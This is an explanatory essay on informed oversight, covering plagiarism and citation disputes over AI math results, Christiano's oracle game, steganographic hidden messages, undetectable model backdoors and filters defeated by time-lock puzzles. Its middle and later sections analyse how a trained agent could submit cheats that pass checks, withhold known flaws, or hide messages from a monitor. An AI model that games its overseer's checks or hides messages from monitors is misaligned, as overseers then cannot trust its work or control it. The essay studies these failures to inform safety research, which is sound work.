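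OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026, came with a Lean certificate for each result. Within days, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, mathematicians objected that two of the ten used recent ideas without properly citing them, a complaint that did not require disputing the proofs.

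One of the two papers improves the best known limit on how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, calls the result stunning. But on the paper's second page he found a technique, presented as its first innovation, that he and a collaborator had published in 2016. A Google search for the technique's obvious keywords had returned their paper as the first result. Miller suggests that either OpenAI was careless about citations or its model had learned the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer find the right papers to cite. He told Scientific American that the pattern looked deliberate and pointed to misconduct. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small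 updates to the paper.

An ordinary search would have exposed this flaw, but the person who noticed it was the source's own author, like the plaintiffs in the copyright cases. An overseer scoring the proof on the day it was written would have had to think to search for that technique among all the others in the paper.

The other disputed result shows that some groups (a kind of algebraic structure) are not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a particular way. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician at Cambridge, and colleagues traced the ideas in its key step to papers from 2016 and 2019, though the combination was apparently new. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the step creative. Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to attribute the ideas properly, but he criticised the claim in the company's publicity that there had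 been no progress for a decade.

Thom had discussed unpublished work on the problem with ChatGPT for months, according to 新智元's *OpenAI再爆惊天丑闻，窃走20年成果，顶级数学家怒了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. He later asked OpenAI whether those conversations had entered the training data or were available to the model while it worked. An OpenAI researcher replied that neither had happened. Because the alleged source was never published, only the company's own records could settle the matter, not a search of the literature.

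According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI announced a solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and said it had checked the work in Lean. A dispute over credit followed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of AI models, according to Simon Willison's weblog. After a breakthrough in August, they learned that an OpenAI team was working on a related problem with a similar approach. The dispute is mainly about people's conduct, but a Lean certificate can't help resolve it either.

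The largest release came on October 6. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 open problems, 42% of which had a complete Lean certificate at the time. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by October 10. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) also mentions corrections and withdrawals. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI sets out protocols for citations and revisions and promises better citations in future releases. It provides summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders cannot examine even a condensed account of how the model reached most of the proofs.

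The most celebrated October result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which governs how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so there is little room for a mismatch with the intended theorem. There is also little doubt that the theorem is new, because number theorists had wanted such a result for generations and would have noticed if anyone had published it. That attention substitutes for a literature search, and the obscure Erdős problems did not receive it.

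The ideas in a proof get no such protection. The zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A new theorem can rest on old techniques, as most human theorems do, and then the question is whether the authors credited the people who invented those techniques.

### When the system cannot name its source

The novel-writing agent in the plagiarism example can identify the book it copied, so the overseer's problem is getting it to disclose the source. A language model may be unable to identify its source at all. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that current models keep no record of which documents a passage they produce came from, and in general cannot recover that information. When users ask for references, the models often invent them.

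Gupta and Pruthi's memory test roughly measures how well a model can recognize plagiarism without the source. GPT-4o had written all 480 disguised copies, each from a paper in its instructions. When it was later shown a copy without the source or a search engine, it detected the plagiarism in only about a third of cases. The test is an imperfect guide to copying from training data, because the source papers may not have been in GPT-4o's training data. But it shows that a model that can produce a copy may not be able to recognize one.

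Aletheia's solution to problem 652 contains a milder failure. It credits a theorem to a 1992 paper by Pach and Sharir, but the mathematicians who checked it could not find such a result. A similar theorem, with different exponents, appears in a 1998 paper by the same pair. The citation looks like a genuine attempt to name a source that the system recalled only in part.

An AI system that cannot identify the source it copied can truthfully submit an empty list of sources. Reports, in which an agent supplies extra information to help its overseer, may therefore fail even if the overseer rewards honesty perfectly. The system could search the literature afterwards, as Aletheia did when it located five published solutions, but it would then have to look for the source like anyone else.

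Mossel describes how using a model to search for earlier work can make matters worse. When the model reports that it could not find a result, the user announces the result as a discovery, and the original author goes uncredited without any deliberate deception.

Tracing an output back to the training data would avoid relying on the model's memory. A text search can do this for exact wording. Gupta and Pruthi cite 2024 work by Lu and colleagues that found substantial word-for-word matches between AI-written poems and text on the web. Ideas are harder to trace. Mossel writes that none of the major commercial developers publishes its training data. IBM does, however, for its Granite models. Even with full access, the source might be in another language or use different notation, so the search would face the same difficulty as searching a library for a thoroughly reworded novel.

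Mossel treats an output as evidence of plagiarism if someone can point to a near-duplicate in the training data, and as evidence of reasoning if no one can. This test is too simple, because a system can solve a problem independently even when the answer was in its training data, and a failed search may only mean that the searchers missed the source. Mossel also extrapolates in expecting models to reproduce ideas as they reproduce text. A better suggestion in the paper is to compare how well models answer questions settled long ago with how well they answer questions settled only recently. If the two sets are equally hard, much better performance on the older questions would suggest that the models rely heavily on memory.

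Unwitting copying also changes the original problem, because an agent that cannot identify its source has no private knowledge to exploit. Training could still encourage copying if copies score well.

Gupta and Pruthi and Feng and colleagues examined the work of finished systems, so their results cannot show whether training a system on novelty scores increases copying. Researchers could test this by taking a model whose training data is public, rewarding it for work that an automatic detector accepts as original, and comparing its rate of copying before and after. They would need to plant some of the sources themselves to count the copies that the detector missed.

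## The oracle game: plagiarism in mathematical form

Christiano's March 2016 post also gives a mathematical version of the plagiarism example, in which cleverness doesn't help and one can count how much work each side has to do. The original example depends on guesses about libraries, such as how long it takes to compare two novels and how much a good index helps, so anyone who trusts capable overseers can reply that a clever enough reader would find a shortcut.

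### The rules

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of one fixed kind. A player gives it an input and gets an answer, but can't look inside to see where the answer came from. Christiano's oracle, O, takes a string of bits (0s and 1s) and returns another string of the same length. It always returns the same answer for the same input.

Both players can think without limit, but each can ask O only a limited number of questions. Theorists call this a query-complexity model because it counts only questions (queries), not other reasoning. The oracle's answers stand in for logical facts. They are all fixed before the game begins, but a player learns one only by asking.

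The task is a string $x$, and the agent has to produce a string $y$ that is ten times as long. Its true value is

$$U(x,y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y = O(zxx) \text{ for some } z,\\ 1 & \text{if } O(y) \text{ begins with } x \text{ and no such } z \text{ exists},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $zxx$ means the string $z$ followed by two copies of $x$. The combined string must be as long as $y$, so $z$ is eight times as long as $x$. The oracle also has one built-in regularity: if $y = O(zxx)$, then $O(y)$ begins with $x$. Any $y$ produced this way therefore looks like a success but has no value.

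### One question against 2^80

For example, suppose $x$ has 10 bits, so $y$ has 100 and $z$ has 80, and O is random apart from the built-in regularity.

An honest agent asks O about one candidate after another until the first 10 bits of an answer match $x$. Each answer matches with probability $1/2^{10}$, so the search takes about 1,024 questions on average. Thinking harder does not shorten the search, because earlier answers don't help predict the next one.

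The natural test for the overseer is to ask O about $y$ and see whether the answer begins with $x$. This takes one question, so checking the work seems to take about a thousandth as many questions as doing it, which would normally put an overseer in a very good position.

To cheat, the agent picks any $z$, asks O about $zxx$ and submits the answer. This also takes one question. The agent doesn't have to check the result, because the built-in regularity guarantees that it will pass.

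To expose the cheat, the overseer has to find $z$, and nothing in $y$ points to it. Trying every possibility takes up to $2^{80}$ questions, or about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$. At a billion questions a second, that is 38 million years. An overseer that asked a million questions, about a thousand times as many as the honest agent needs, would have less than one chance in $10^{18}$ of finding $z$. (Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, nevertheless applies random checks with very large penalties to this game.)

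Each part of the game corresponds to something in the plagiarism example:

| Oracle game | Plagiarism example |
| --- | --- |
| $O(y)$ begins with $x$ | The novel is good |
| The strings $O(zxx)$ | The good novels already in the library |
| $z$ | The title of the source |
| Asking about $zxx$ | Taking that book off the shelf |
| Trying every $z$ | Comparing the novel with every book |

Like the title of a copied novel, $z$ is a certificate that the output is bad, and the overseer could check it with one question. To clear an honest string completely, the overseer would have to try all $2^{80}$ possibilities and find that none fits.

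Longer tasks make the overseer's position worse. Each extra bit in $x$ doubles the honest search and multiplies the overseer's search by 256, while cheating still takes one question.

The regularity Christiano built into the oracle represents the fact that published novels are often good, which is why anyone would copy them. One could object that this rigs the oracle, but without the regularity only about one in 1,024 of the strings $O(zxx)$ would pass the test, as with any other strings.

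### Rare flaws and what the agent picks

About $2^{90}$ of the $2^{100}$ possible outputs pass the overseer's test. At most $2^{80}$ of the passing strings are cheats, because each $z$ produces only one. A passing string picked at random is therefore honest about 99.9% of the time. An overseer that knew these figures but nothing about how the agent worked might reasonably give every passing string a score of 0.999.

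But the agent doesn't pick at random from the strings that pass. It submits one that it can find, and the cheats are by far the easiest to find. How much this affects the score depends on how many questions the agent may ask:

| Questions allowed | Average score for honest search | Average score for cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 10,000 | over 0.999 | 1 |

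The table gives every passing string a score of 1. The honest agent's average true value is almost the same as its score, while the cheat's true value is always 0. With 100 questions, training on the score strongly favours cheating. With 10,000, the two methods score almost equally, so any penalty for computing time would favour cheating.

*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*, a response to Christiano's post, describes this second situation. When many strategies look good to the overseer, the agent may choose among them arbitrarily, and some may be bad. The response proposes a bonus for varied outputs, but Christiano suspects in the comments that the agent in his game would just submit $O(zxx)$ for a random $z$.

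The share of flawed outputs among all acceptable-looking ones is therefore a poor guide to how often a trained agent will submit them. If someone could somehow recognize cheats and inspected a random sample of all passing strings, they would find about one cheat in a thousand, even if every string the agent submitted was a cheat.

Flawed plans may be common. In the same comments, Christiano points out that good plans may be tightly constrained, while a subtle bug in one step leaves a lot of freedom in the others. Suppose a sound plan has ten steps with two workable options each, for a total of 1,024 sound plans. If a hidden mistake in the first step lets each of the other nine steps take any of ten forms and still look fine, there are a billion flawed plans. An agent that picked at random from the acceptable-looking plans would then almost always pick a bad one, even if it had no preference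 for outputs that are easy to produce.

### The list of questions

The overseer could settle the matter by reading the list of questions the agent asked. If the list contains a question of the form $zxx$ to which O answered $y$, the string is a cheat and scores 0.

If it contains no such question, the agent found $y$ by searching, and the overseer can safely give $y$ a score of about 0.999. There is roughly one chance in a thousand that $y$ equals $O(zxx)$ for some $z$ that nobody has tried. The agent would then have copied nothing, like someone who composes Keats's ode again, but $y$ would still be worthless by the rules of the game. Neither the agent nor the overseer knows whether this has happened, so the score now meets jessicat's condition of being an efficient estimate relative to the agent.

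A trained neural network does not come with such a list. It turns inputs into outputs through an enormous number of arithmetical operations, none of them labelled as a question or an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from these operations how a network produces its behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field and report that its explanations are often incomplete. Researchers may find one pathway that contributes to a behaviour and miss the others. Most methods for tracing a computation also explain a single token (a word or part of a word), whereas a novel has many thousands. Barez and colleagues regard these as open challenges, not fundamental barriers.

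A list that left out 1% of the agent's questions would still expose 99% of the cheats if the omissions were random, but they may not be. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested circuits, which are small parts of a network meant to explain how it does a task. In one task, the language model GPT-2 small reads a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, and it has to continue with the other name. The researchers took four circuits for this task, one worked out by hand and three found by algorithms. For each circuit, they replaced the activity of the rest of the network with averages and checked whether the circuit still gave the model's answer.

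The circuits reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its wrong ones. So an explanation can account for nearly everything a network does well and still fail to explain most of its errors, which an overseer needs to understand.

When Zhang and colleagues added 63 omitted pieces to the handmade circuit, its agreement with the model's errors on fresh sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, with hardly any loss on correct answers. However, they found these pieces by looking for ones that reproduced known errors. An overseer looking for undetectable flaws has no known examples to work from unless it plants some. The results also varied between tasks. In a task about completing the documentation of computer code, one circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. GPT-2 small is also a tiny model by current standards, and it was making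 innocent mistakes on an artificial task, so these percentages are weak evidence of how well anyone could trace a copied idea through a large model.

The logs of agents that look things up, such as Aletheia, already contain part of the list. They don't include what the model learned in training, because in the game's terms the agent asked those questions long before it received the task.

### What the model leaves out

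Christiano's players start each task without any answers from O, so the list covers everything the agent has learned. But a trained system starts with whatever it retained from its training data. The overseer might have access to the same data, but it may not draw the same lessons from it.

The game is also designed so that intelligence doesn't help. Even an unlimited thinker can't guess a random oracle's next answer better than anyone else. (Related examples by jessicat replace the oracle with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse.) Real subjects have patterns that a clever overseer can use, so the game is a worst case. The overseer's prospects in a real task depend on how much structure the task has.

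In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask how a weak checker can verify a powerful AI system's work when that work relies on an oracle, and when structure is enough to make this possible. The oracle might represent human judgement or the contents of the web. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already shown that no method can verify every computation of this kind. If the result depends on every answer from a random oracle being right, the checker has to confirm all of them.

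Changing a single one of the oracle's $2^{80}$ answers could make the claim that $y$ is not a cheat false. Chen and colleagues have methods for two easier cases. In one, the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, so the checker needs only a sample of them. In the other, the oracle follows a simple algebraic formula. Originality satisfies neither condition in Christiano's game, but other qualities might. If the value of a long report depends on a thousand small judgements and a few mistakes do no harm, sampling could work well.

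The game also has no other player who might tell the overseer about $z$. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game with two all-powerful debaters and a judge who can read only a few bits of what they write. One debater can write out a whole computation, and the other points to a mistake for the judge to check. The number of bits the judge has to read grows only logarithmically with the computation's size. A rival added to Christiano's game could similarly expose a cheat by naming the 80 bits of $z$, which the overseer would confirm with one question. But the rival would first have to find $z$. If it could ask only a limited number of questions, like the other players, it would do no better than the overseer.

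The game's largest simplification is probably its definition of knowledge. A player knows an answer if it has asked the question, so comparing what two players know only requires comparing two lists of questions. In a later post, *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define what it would mean for an overseer to be better informed than an arbitrary computation, and it is hard to specify even what the computation knows. For example, it seems natural to say that a program "knows" 113,327 is prime if it outputs 1 for that number and would have output 0 if the number had been composite. This test depends on what would have happened if a fact of arithmetic had been false, and Christiano is unsure whether anyone can make that precise.

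His definition is based on an outside observer's trust and avoids the word "knowledge". Roughly, the overseer is better informed if an observer who learned both sides' estimates of any quantity would always trust the overseer's. In the oracle game, an overseer with the full list of questions passes this test easily. For a neural network, the overseer would have to match every belief one could reasonably ascribe to the computation, including those implicit in rules of thumb that training selected because they worked.

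## Hidden messages, Sudoku and one-way functions

A plagiarist could prove that its novel is bad by naming the source, but an honest author has no short proof that a novel is original. For some other tasks the reverse is true, and an agent that has done well can prove it quickly. jessicat gives two small examples of each kind. The kind of task largely determines whether an overseer can get honest work simply by asking for evidence.

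### Four outputs that are hard to judge

In one example, the agent solves a Sudoku and hands in only some of its entries. These entries are good if they belong to some full solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but it has many solutions, and most of those the overseer finds will disagree with the agent's entries. To judge the entries, the overseer has to solve a harder puzzle that includes them as clues. A computer can do this almost instantly for a newspaper's nine-by-nine grid, so the example needs a much larger one, perhaps 900 by 900. No known method reliably completes large grids quickly.

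Two examples use a one-way function, which as far as anyone knows is infeasible to reverse. jessicat suggests SHA-256, a standard function that turns any string of bits into a string of 256 bits. In one version, the overseer wants a string $y$ that equals $O(111x)$, where $O$ is the one-way function and $111x$ is three 1s followed by any 128-bit string $x$. The agent picks an $x$ and computes $y$ in one step. An overseer that sees only $y$ might have to try all $2^{128}$ inputs, which would take about $10^{22}$ years at a billion a second.

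In the opposite version, the overseer wants a string that does not equal $O(111x)$ for any $x$. The agent should simply toss a coin 256 times. At most one string in $2^{128}$ is bad, so a random string is almost certainly fine. But an agent that wanted a bad string could still make one in a single step, and the overseer could not tell it from a random one. (The limit on the length of $x$ matters. If $x$ could be as long as the agent liked, almost every string would probably equal $O(111x)$ for some $x$, and there would be hardly any good outputs.)

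The remaining example is a picture of a cat that may carry a message for somebody else. Hiding a message inside something innocent-looking is called steganography. If the overseer can't tell which pictures carry messages, it has to give them all the same score.

### Proofs that an output is good or bad

A comment beneath jessicat's article sorts the four examples by the kind of certificate they allow. Plagiarism fits into the same scheme:

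| Output | Short proof that it is good | Short proof that it is bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of a Sudoku solution | The full grid | None known |
| String that should equal $O(111x)$ | The input $x$ | None known |
| String that should not equal $O(111x)$ | None known | The input $x$ |
| Cat picture that should hold no message | None known | The message and the choices the agent made in encrypting it |
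| Novel that should be original | None known | The title of the source |

For the top two rows, the overseer can announce that it will give points only to outputs that come with a proof. An agent with a good output then gains by showing its proof, and an agent with a bad one has no proof to show. On the 900-by-900 grid, the overseer only has to check that the full solution fits the clues and the agent's entries, and that each of the 2,700 rows, columns and boxes contains every number once. The drawback is that an agent that found good entries without completing the grid gets no points.

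The rule fails for the other three rows. If the overseer demands proof that a picture is clean, honest agents fail along with dishonest ones. If the overseer gives full points unless someone demonstrates a flaw, an agent that knows of a flaw gains by keeping quiet. The cheats in the oracle game pose the same problem. The comment therefore asks how an overseer could draw out the arguments against an output, and adds that realistic tasks will have many arguments on both sides. A separate critic rewarded for finding flaws would have to do the same search as the overseer, like the rival in the oracle game.

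A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. "Is this output good?" is an NP question for the Sudoku entries and a coNP question for the novel. (Strictly, the classes describe families of ever larger problems, so a single grid or a function with a fixed output length only illustrates them.) Questions that a computer can answer quickly without any proof are in both classes. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some questions have short proofs for only one of the two answers.

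All of these difficulties assume that finding a certificate is much harder than checking one. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku to explain P versus NP, the open question of whether this is ever true. If P equals NP, a computer that can check a proof quickly can also find one quickly, at least in theory. The overseer could then find the title, the input or the hidden message on its own. Most experts expect that P does not equal NP, but that would show only that some puzzles are hard. For the examples to work, an agent needs a way to produce puzzles, along with their answers, that are nearly always hard for the overseer. One-way functions would provide this, but nobody has proved that they exist.

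Cryptography contains both kinds of output. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an AI-discovered attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that an attack like this is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. Anthropic's announcement also included a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. That claim is harder to check, since nobody can simply run the attack and watch it succeed.

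A new cipher is more like the novel, because a working attack is a short proof that the cipher is bad, but its designer has no comparably short proof that it is good. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a joint statement on cryptography that such systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". A designer who knew of a weakness and wanted to exploit it would have an incentive to let those attempts fail.

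### A picture for a third party

Taylor and colleagues give the fullest version of the cat picture example. System A draws cats, and system B must ensure that A is not sending messages to system C. The finest detail in the image data should be random noise, so A could replace it with a message that looks like random noise.

The example relies on public-key encryption, in which the recipient publishes one key and keeps another private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. A and B both know C's public key, and neither knows the private one. A can therefore write to C without having met it or agreed on a secret, and B can't read the message, despite having the same background information as A.

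B doesn't need to read the message, though, only to notice that there is one. So the encrypted text also has to be computationally indistinguishable from noise. Let $X$ be a picture with ordinary noise and $Y$ a picture with a message. They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every test $D$ that anyone could feasibly run,

$$\big|\Pr[D(X)=1]-\Pr[D(Y)=1]\big| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $D=1$ means that the test raises an alarm and $\varepsilon$ is a number so small that nobody could notice the difference in practice. Cryptographers require $\varepsilon$ to shrink extremely quickly as the keys get longer.

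This is why a more intelligent overseer has no advantage. The condition covers every feasible test, including those nobody has thought of yet, so ingenuity in designing tests can't help. The agent doesn't have to be clever, because encrypting a message is a routine calculation. The overseer would benefit from C's private key, a record of the choices A made while encrypting, or a mathematical discovery that breaks the encryption.

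The overseer also can't make up for weak tests with heavy penalties, as it could to some extent with plagiarism. Suppose that, under the best feasible test, the probability of an alarm is only $2^{-80}$ higher for a picture with a message than for a clean one, and that the agent gains a hundredth of a point by hiding a message. The penalty for an alarm would have to exceed $10^{22}$ points to deter the agent, and clean pictures would incur that penalty almost as often as pictures with messages.

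In the oracle game, the agent had a reason to cheat because cheating took less work than honest search. Here, a clean picture is at least as easy to make as one with a hidden message, and it earns the same score. An agent that cares only about its score is therefore indifferent between the two. Training on these scores also can't teach the agent either to hide messages or to leave them out.

In Christiano's version, the motive is a reward that an outside attacker promises the agent for slipping something into its output that the overseer can't detect. Any reward is enough, however small, because the hidden addition doesn't lower the agent's score. But the promise only works on an agent that values something the attacker controls. The agent in Christiano's own training game responds only to the overseer's score, so either the attacker would need some influence over that score or the agent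 must have picked up other goals. The example therefore shows that the score cannot discourage hidden messages, but whether there will be any depends on the agent and on who else is trying to influence it.

### Theorems about hiding

Researchers have proved several results of this kind, each by showing that anyone who could detect the hidden thing could also solve some problem that mathematicians believe is infeasible.

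In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved that if one-way functions exist, two people who share a secret can exchange hidden messages that an eavesdropper cannot detect. They define a "channel" as the innocent messages the sender might otherwise have sent, with the probability of each, and call the hiding secure if no feasible test can distinguish the sender's messages from the channel. In the later journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford note that the sender must be able to draw samples from the channel. This restricts a person who wants to imitate ordinary photographs much more than it restricts an AI system whose own usual pictures are the innocent ones. The journal version also lists one-way functions as a necessary condition, but other researchers have since built a secure scheme without assuming them.

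The system that draws cats shares no secret with C, so this case needs a stronger result. *Public-Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper, 2004) describes the first methods for parties who share no secret to exchange hidden messages that are provably secure under standard cryptographic assumptions. An observer with unlimited computing power could always detect such messages, so the theorem applies only to overseers that can do a feasible amount of computing, which includes any real overseer.

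These results concern what an observer can learn from the message itself, whereas *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) proposes looking at the message's effects. A hidden message is useful only to those who can decode it. If one AI system passes difficult programming tests much more often after reading another's notes, while a system that cannot decode the notes gains far less, the notes probably contain something hidden. The overseer doesn't have to find anything odd in the notes, but does need access to the recipient or another system that can decode them. In the cat-picture example, the overseer has neither.

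An output can also be a program. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns a model with a backdoor that lets anyone with the secret key get an application approved by making a tiny change to it. The bank can't find the backdoor by testing the model's accuracy, because ordinary applications almost never contain such a change.

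Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results about undetectable backdoors. If the bank can only submit applications and see the answers, the company can put a backdoor in any model, and without the key the bank can't find even one application on which the altered and original models differ. This relies on digital signatures that nobody can forge. For two simple kinds of model, the backdoor stays undetectable even if the bank can inspect the whole model and all the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers used in it. The proof for one kind of model assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and the proof for the other assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Neither kind is much like a modern language model,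 and Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, turn to filters, which are separate programs that block harmful requests to a language model or harmful answers from it. Their main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which anyone can make quickly but can solve only after a long calculation. A standard puzzle asks for

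$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

the remainder after squaring $r$ over and over, $t$ times, and dividing by $n$. Suppose $n$ is 8,633 and $t$ is a billion. The solver has to do a billion squarings one after another, and extra computers do not speed this up. But someone who knows that 8,633 is 89 times 97 can replace the enormous exponent $2^t$ with its remainder on division by 88 × 96, or 8,448, and finish in fewer than a hundred multiplications. (Real puzzles use numbers so large that nobody can find the factors.)

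A user could lock a harmful request inside such a puzzle and disguise the puzzle as an innocent prompt. A model that spends long enough on the prompt can recover the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot detect it. Ball and colleagues also show that if the user and the model share a secret key, or if the model has a public key, no efficient filter works, even one that runs longer than the model.

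Their theorem about answers is closer to informed oversight, because the filter may use more computing power than the model it checks. For any harmless model, they construct another whose answers are all harmful, but which no efficient filter can tell from the harmless model's answers. However, they define harm using an "oracle" that solves the hidden puzzles, and the puzzles are too hard for anyone to solve in practice. It is hard to think of a real harm that works like this, since something in the world would have to respond to content that no feasible calculation could extract. The cat picture doesn't have this problem because its recipient has a key.

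The results and their assumptions are as follows:

| Result | What stays hidden | From whom | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper and colleagues | Message between people who share a secret | Any efficient observer | One-way functions |
| Von Ahn and Hopper | Message between strangers | Any efficient observer | Standard assumptions behind public-key cryptography |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, any model | Backdoor | Efficient testers that see only the model's answers | Unforgeable digital signatures |
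| Goldwasser and colleagues, two simple kinds of model | Backdoor | Efficient testers that see the whole model | Hard lattice problems, or hard-to-find groups in random networks |
| Ball and colleagues, requests | Harmful request | Filters much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Ball and colleagues, requests with a key | Harmful request | Any efficient filter | One-way functions (shared key) or public-key encryption (public key) |
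| Ball and colleagues, answers | Harmful answer | Any efficient filter, even one slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles |

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit in the other direction. Many attackers add doctored examples to a model's training data instead of writing a backdoor into the model directly. The model then learns from these examples a secret rule for which inputs should trigger the bad behaviour. Kaneko shows that if the rule enters only through the examples' labels, it cannot have cryptographic protection. The model was able to learn the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many of them can learn it by repeating the training. If the rule were too hard to learn this way, the attacker could not have trained the model to follow it.

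Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this pattern. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, and neither did better than chance when the trigger rule was cryptographically hard. This is good news about one common kind of attack, but it is of limited help to an overseer, because Kaneko's defender starts with inputs correctly labelled as triggers, and an overseer facing an undetectable flaw has no such labels. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors that enter through the random numbers used in training, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' work, or through direct changes to the model.

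### How safe the assumptions are

A sufficiently capable overseer might break the encryption, and AI systems have recently made this seem less far-fetched. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warns that public-key encryption depends on "shaky math assumptions". In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses that had been there from the start in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards set by the US standards agency NIST, which use different mathematics. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, discusses a separate Anthropic algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles designed to withstand quantum computers.

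A cleverer overseer therefore gains nothing unless it is clever enough to make a new discovery in mathematics. That discovery would have to break every scheme the agent might use, since the agent could switch to one that still worked. If all public-key encryption failed but one-way functions survived, A could no longer write secretly to a stranger. By Hopper and colleagues' 2002 theorem, it could still do so to a system with which it already shared a secret, such as another copy of itself. The cat picture example would then still hold, but only for recipients that already shared a secret with A.

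### An outlandish example

A more common complaint is that nobody expects an AI system to smuggle out encrypted messages in pictures of cats. Taylor and colleagues concede that the example is "somewhat less plausible" than plagiarism, but say they chose it because it makes the difficulty particularly clear. Christiano also grants that his version is outlandish, but argues that a principled training scheme should still rule it out.

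The reply fits the aim of Taylor and colleagues, who were looking for methods that would keep working as systems became far more capable. They consider a safeguard unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system never discovering some fact or thinking of some strategy. Assuming that the system probably won't think of steganography is a safeguard of this kind. A system can depart from its designers' intentions in many hard-to-detect ways, and a scheme that fails on the clearest case gives little reason for confidence about the others.

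But someone deciding whether to use a particular system next month needs to know how likely the failure is, and the example doesn't show that. An imperfect method may be good enough if no recipient exists and the system shows no sign of seeking one.

Ball and colleagues answer the same complaint about their own deliberately contrived models with an example from computer security. In 2016, a thief used a seemingly artificial flaw in programs on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, to steal over $60 million. This is a fair warning against dismissing a flaw because it looks artificial, but the Ethereum flaw was in software that people were already using and that held money worth stealing. Ball and colleagues prove that there are models no filter can make safe, which refutes the claim that filters always work. They don't show that ordinary training tends to produce such models.

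### Letting the overseer choose the randomness

Some of these examples have a simple fix. The agent can hide things in random-looking data only because it chooses that data, so the overseer could choose it instead. When the overseer wants a string that does not equal $O(111x)$, it can toss the 256 coins itself. When it wants a clean cat picture, it can supply the noise and check that the finished picture contains exactly that noise. jessicat mentions the similar idea of rewarding the agent for generating its output in a provably random way, but doubts that it works for very different problems.

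If the overseer tosses all the coins for the string, the agent has nothing left to do. With the picture, the agent still has to draw the cat, which involves choices. If 1,024 different drawings would please the overseer equally, the agent can convey ten bits of information by choosing among them, without tampering with the noise. To remove this freedom too, the overseer would need a fixed procedure that turns the task and the supplied random numbers into one particular drawing, and a way to check that the agent followed it.

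Goldwasser and colleagues reach the same point with the bank's loan model. Their backdoors for the two simple kinds of model enter only through the random numbers, so the bank could supply these itself and demand proof that the company ran the agreed procedure on them. The company could also prove that it drew the numbers fairly, or several servers could generate them jointly, which works if at least one is honest. But these defences protect only a client who knows exactly what calculation to run and is paying for computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the case where the client also pays for expertise as considerably harder, and leave it open. Most of the help people want from capable AI systems falls into that harder case. For example, someone who asks for a good novel or a research plan can't specify in advance the procedure that would produce it.

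The fix also doesn't address flaws unrelated to randomness. A plagiarist could use the overseer's random numbers as instructed and still copy the book. The overseer could add a separate measure against copying, but Taylor and colleagues worry about a system that can commit plagiarism, steganography "and some third offence that we did not consider".

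## Harmful side effects that only the agent foresees

The examples so far can seem trivial. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime participant in AI safety discussions, told Christiano in an online comment thread that the motivation for the informed oversight problem had never really made sense to him, because it wasn't clear why an AI system needed to create original art. Dai asked for an example with higher stakes.

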